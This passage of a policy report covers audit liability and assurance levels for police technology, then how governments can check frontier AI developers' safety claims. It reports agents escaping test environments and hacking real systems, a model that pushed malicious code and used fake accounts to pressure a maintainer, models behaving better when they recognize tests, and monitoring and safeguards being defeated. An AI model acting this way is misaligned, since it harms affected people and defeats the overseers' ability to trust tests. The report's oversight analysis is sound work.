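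Liability for a bad audit is also unclear. US courts often hold a careless auditor liable only to its client and a few others it knew would rely on its work. A city that relies on a careless audit commissioned by the vendor may therefore have no claim. The city can reduce this risk by requiring the audit contract to name it as a party entitled to rely on the results, and by requiring the auditor to carry insurance. Auditors should be liable for using the wrong method or hiding limitations, but not for every error, because even a well-designed test sometimes gives the wrong result by chance.

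### Levels of assurance

The word "audited" can describe anything from rechecking a vendor's arithmetic to testing its product in secret. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier AI companies. The lowest level covers audits with limited time and access. The highest requires continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

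The same idea would be useful for police technology. A simple scale might look like this:

| Level | What the checker uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor's own records | Edgeworth's audits |
| 2 | The buyer's records | New York comptroller's audit |
| 3 | Test cases that the vendor doesn't control | NPL's face recognition test |
| 4 | Repeated, unannounced tests of the system in use | The monthly test described above, repeated after updates |

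A city could require level 1 for software that sorts parking complaints, and level 3 or 4 for a system that sends armed officers to an address. A higher level doesn't mean a better product, because a system can do badly in a level 4 test. A buyer should prefer a known error rate of 20 percent to an unknown one. The main risk of such a scale is that vendors will advertise the level and leave out the result.

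### What small towns can share

Testing is relatively expensive for small buyers because the number of cases they need to check doesn't fall in proportion to the size of the town. New York needs to check 273 of its 940 monthly alerts. A town with 200 alerts a year needs to check 132, about half as many. Durham's entire pilot cost about $225,000, so a $76,000 test would have added a third to the cost.

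Ten towns that use the same product could split the cost, paying about $7,600 each, and share a panel of experts, a library of control sounds and a statistician. If each town contributed 39 alerts, the combined result would have a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but each town's own result would have a margin of about 16. A 16-point margin is narrow enough to identify a town where the system hardly works, but too wide to compare similar towns. Towns with unusual buildings or a lot of fireworks should add cases of their own.

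Towns could also agree to buy only from vendors that complete a standard fact sheet. The GovAI Coalition's form is a good starting point. For a detector, the sheet should give the version and threshold tested, the test date, who chose the test cases and who paid for the test. It should also give the numbers of correct alerts, false alerts and missed events, so that buyers can calculate precision and recall themselves.

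Contract terms are even easier to share. GSA is supposed to run an online repository where federal agencies can exchange standard clauses and other tools for buying AI, and towns could set up something similar. Such a collection is useful only if members also report products that disappointed them. In January 2023 the Department of Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool for suicide prevention because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. The department was buying several other AI systems for the same purpose, but its officials told GAO that nobody had written down the lessons from the first one.

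## Can governments check the safety claims of frontier AI developers?

Governments can check some safety claims well. A test can show that a model can hack a company network, that attackers can get past its safeguards, or that a monitoring system misses planted examples of bad behavior. But no test yet shows that the risk of a catastrophe is low. The British and American bodies that test frontier models also need the developers' consent.

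### A claim of low risk

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published a 186-page safety report in August 2026 that rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging the company's safety research. The previous report rated the risk as "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

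Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about would be small, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. The claim about unknown misalignment rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave. Anthropic judges that each line on its own makes hidden misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

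Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are independent. Suppose a reviewer starts by thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that each piece of evidence is five times as likely to look reassuring if the model isn't severely misaligned as if it is. Four independent pieces that all look reassuring would reduce the chance to about 0.02 percent. If all four could be misleading for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever it might be watched, they count as one, and the chance is still about 2 percent. An outside reviewer therefore has to examine both the individual pieces of evidence and how they depend on one another.

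A claim that a risk is "low" is also hard to refute, because yearly risks of one in 100 and one in 10,000 could both pass as low unless the company gives a number.

### METR's answer

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

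If models are safe only because their capabilities are limited, that safety lasts only until the next big improvement. The report covers models as of July 15, 2026. When METR's review came out more than three months later, Anthropic already had newer models.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about that part of the argument. But METR itself called the review "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied entirely on what Anthropic had written and ran no tests for the review. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it did neither.

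In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different part of the previous report, about the risk that AI would automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

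METR has twice accepted Anthropic's conclusion that risk is low while finding the company's argument for it inadequate. A government that reads only that an outside evaluator agreed would miss the problem with the argument. A police chief who read only that an auditor had confirmed ShotSpotter's 97 percent accuracy figure would make a similar mistake.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic also makes claims about how much AI speeds up its own research, which matter for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice problems. In August it said publicly that the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite. The central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said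 the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

Readers of the public statement would hardly have guessed that the estimate was so close to the cutoff, though the statement wasn't false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing (November 2026) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

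METR spent the autumn evaluating Anthropic from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The work took roughly 1,100 hours, only about twice as long as a careful test of one month's ShotSpotter alerts would take. The evaluators saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

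The public can check only some of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

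The evidence that METR could publish supports a wide range of estimates. METR's main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities, is that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR's judgment that progress has been around twice as fast therefore rests partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic can examine.

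### What governments have of their own

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is the most active government tester and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. According to *USA*, a written question and answer in Parliament (Reed and Elmore, 2026), AISI continues to test the world's most capable models before their release. But its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, so a developer could refuse, deliver a model too late for a thorough test, or exclude its internal models.

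The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also depends on agreements with developers. AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, and in 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Governments need no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI has tested several and found that leading ones performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

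The European Commission's AI Office can legally demand access, but it also has to write guidance, coordinate national regulators and enforce the rest of the rules on general-purpose models. It gets technical help from outside organizations, including METR.

| Body | Resources | Power to demand access | Usual route to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | None | Voluntary agreements |
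| US CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor (2024) | None | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff across all its duties (2025) | Yes, since August 2026 | Information requests and evaluations |

British ministers have not decided whether to give AISI such powers. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The chair of the House of Commons science committee then asked in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In a letter to another committee, also in July, AI minister Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

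### When a test confirms a danger

AISI's clearest recent result supports a developer's claim that its own model is dangerous. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

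On December 1, AISI reported its own test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. This one was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, yet both models took it over in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's rating.

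Capabilities had changed quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier AISI range, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 60 percent. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, so the imprecision hardly matters for a claim about capability.

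The December test is still only a partial check of OpenAI's rating. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Real companies have staff who notice intruders and software that raises alarms, and AISI had already listed the absence of both as gaps in its ranges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security-testing firm Irregular, comes closer to the part of the definition about real systems. Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, but none of the "elite" ones. Together, the two tests suggest that OpenAI was right to treat the model as potentially critical, though they don't establish that it can break into most well-defended organizations.

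AISI also ran the test with the model's safeguards switched off, so the results show what Astra could do for someone who got past them, but not how hard that would be. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards to match the model's abilities. Checking this claim requires a different test, in which experts try to defeat the safeguards. AISI runs these tests too, and in February 2026 it described an automated method that finds ways around even the best-defended systems. Here again, a successful attack proves that the safeguards can be defeated, but a failed one shows only that these testers couldn't do it in the time they had.

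### Which lessons carry over from policing?

Police technology vendors often choose a measure that makes their product look good, and AI developers can similarly write and revise their own definitions of danger. Anthropic's August report lists new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. The company may have had good reasons, since early thresholds can turn out to be badly worded. But a government that relies on a threshold should keep the old version and ask whether the model would have crossed it.

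Test settings matter as much for AI models as the match threshold does for face recognition. AISI found that letting models use more computing power in a test changes which tasks they can solve. A developer that stops each attempt early can therefore make its model look weaker, and so safer, than it would be in the hands of a well-funded attacker. A safety report should state how much computing power each attempt was allowed, and a government tester should try allowing more.

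The version a government tests may also differ from the one in use, because developers release models every few weeks and change the safeguards around them. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, that it had not noticed earlier. According to ai.rud.is, the company then retroactively raised its risk rating for one category of chemical and biological threats, though not above "low". A laboratory test of the classifier would not have revealed the gap. An inspector who sent harmless test requests through the live product every week might have found it much sooner, and the same check would work for many other safeguards.

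Developers also hold nearly all the records of what their models do. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company noticed them in August while collecting material for METR. Having to assemble complete records for METR therefore helped expose the gap before METR had reviewed any transcripts.

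Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search. If the search catches a share r of such incidents, the chance that it catches all four is:

r × r × r × r = r⁴

A search that catches 47 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of finding all four, so finding them shows with 95 percent confidence only that the search catches more than about 47 percent. The true bound is weaker because all four came from tests built by the same outside firm, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

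An outside checker could measure this much better by hiding a few hundred transcripts of realistic bad behavior among ordinary ones, without telling the developer which they were, and counting how many the developer's monitors flagged. This is like testing a gunshot detector by firing rounds near it. The test can't include forms of misbehavior that nobody has thought of, but it would put a number on the developer's claim that its monitoring is effective. AISI and METR have both attacked companies' internal monitoring systems to look for weaknesses.

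### What does not carry over

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check predictions of one against outcomes the way Chicago could count how many ShotSpotter alerts led to evidence of a crime. The absence of catastrophes so far is only weak evidence that the next generation of models is safe, because those models will have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

Governments can't fill the gap just by running more tests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, the same number as for Pieces' medical summaries. At $168 each, the median in AISI's December test, those trials would cost about $50 million, more than half of AISI's yearly budget. A popular model might perform millions of comparable tasks, so even a rate of one in 100,000 could mean dozens of failures. Testers also can't stage a real catastrophe, so they have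 to test for a milder substitute, such as a model copying itself out of a simulated laboratory, and then argue that the two are related.

Red-teamers partly avoid this problem by looking for the situations in which failure is most likely instead of sampling ordinary use. This finds failures far more efficiently, but it doesn't produce a real-world failure rate because nobody knows how often those situations arise.

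Models can also often tell when they are in a test. A microphone doesn't behave better when an auditor is present, but a model may. If a model recognizes a share a of the tests and behaves well in all of those:

failure rate in tests = (1 − a) × failure rate in real use

Suppose a model would do something harmful in 1 percent of real cases, but recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those. It will fail only 0.1 percent of tests, so testers will need about 3,000 trials, instead of 300, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it recognizes every test, no number of trials will reveal the problem. Recognizing a test isn't proof of bad intent, and a model may behave the same way whether or not it recognizes one. But good behavior is weaker evidence of safety when the model may have recognized the test, and Anthropic's own report lists this among the limitations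 of its case.

Disguising a test is hard. When AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was, the agent still named the institute and identified one of its human operators. Test cases may be better drawn from real work, with the names and outcomes changed as little as possible.

During an AISI hacking test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Newer Claude models did this less when AISI replayed the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If training explains it, the newer models are safer, but if awareness does, they may only be better at recognizing AISI's tests. Both organizations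 have the same test results, so more results of the same kind are unlikely to settle the question.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says people talk too readily about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. Cotra argues that companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on safety tests. Cotra concludes that companies should publish their evidence so that the field can develop standards, since other researchers learn very little from an evaluator's private verdict. AISI plans to publish proposals for international technical standards before the next G20 summit in Miami.

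### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August.

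The law lets the Commission verify a claim but doesn't require it to do so before a model's release. A voluntary code of practice goes a little further and calls for developers to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, for instance when a developer can't find a qualified one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments that states the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens lives. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company makes reasonably and in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar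 disclosure rules, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a new state office to oversee developers.

| Law | What developers must disclose or do | Does anyone outside have to check? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | No, but the Commission may |
| California SB 53 | Publish safety plans and risk summaries, report incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety plans, report incidents | No |

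Disclosure is still useful because regulators, journalists and employees can compare a company's conduct with its published plan, and California protects employees who report serious dangers. But a company can limit what it promises. Critics quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contained nothing binding on models it uses internally. Chief executive Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. The penalties are also modest. A violation in California carries a fine of at most $1 million, while a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million in Europe.

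The biggest gap in these laws is companies' internal use of their own models. Anthropic's risk report treats a catastrophe from the company's own use of its models as more likely than one from customers' use, because staff give the models access to code, computers and research. The EU's rules mostly apply once a company puts a model on the market. California requires companies to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's emergency office, but that office doesn't test AI models.

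The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarized on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations may test the limits of the Commission's powers. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Commission could examine a widely used model but not a test in which an unreleased model attacked other systems.

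The US Congress could also replace the state laws with weaker or stronger federal ones. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law, according to Mowshowitz.

### How much should outsiders see?

The access a checker needs depends on the claim:

| Access | What it can test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The product that customers use | Whether attackers can defeat the safeguards | AISI's automated attacks |
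| The model without safeguards | What it could do in the wrong hands | AISI's December hacking test |
| Logs and monitoring systems | Whether the company notices bad behavior | AISI's and METR's attacks on monitors |
| Internal data, documents and staff | Whether the public account matches the private one | METR's November assessment |
| The model's internal workings | Whether it is hiding abilities | AISI's comparison of ten detection methods |

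A claim that catastrophic risk is low needs all five. Governments mostly have the first two.

Developers have good reasons to be careful about who can access their models. A copy of a frontier model is worth billions of dollars to a rival and could be dangerous if criminals got it, and each additional organization with access gives thieves another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026. First, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. Later, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

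Secrecy about research methods can serve safety too. If Anthropic has found a way to make models improve faster, publishing it would help competitors do the same, which people worried about the pace of AI want to avoid. But secrecy also protects the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction.

Anthropic has begun giving METR more access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), in October it gave six METR staff almost the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space, and it can no longer veto their published risk analysis. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

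Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison is badly misleading because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which the rules for financial auditors would prohibit. METR discloses those ties, and they don't seem to have made it timid, since it publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence in May, October and November. Gyges's point about access is harder to answer, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can't insist on seeing the company's next report, even if it is free to criticize the current one.

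Governments could check a developer's safety claims without making the confidential evidence public. Officials with security clearance could read the full evidence on the developer's premises, run their own tests on its computers, and publish only their conclusions and a list of what they had to leave out. Intelligence and nuclear regulators already handle secrets this way. The developer would lose little confidentiality, and the public would have a second opinion on whether the redacted evidence supports the developer's claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress should obtain METR's complete November report, by subpoena if necessary.

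A committee of the British Parliament has already asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He recognized the case for keeping the material from the public but saw no reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and gave the company until December 11 to send a copy.
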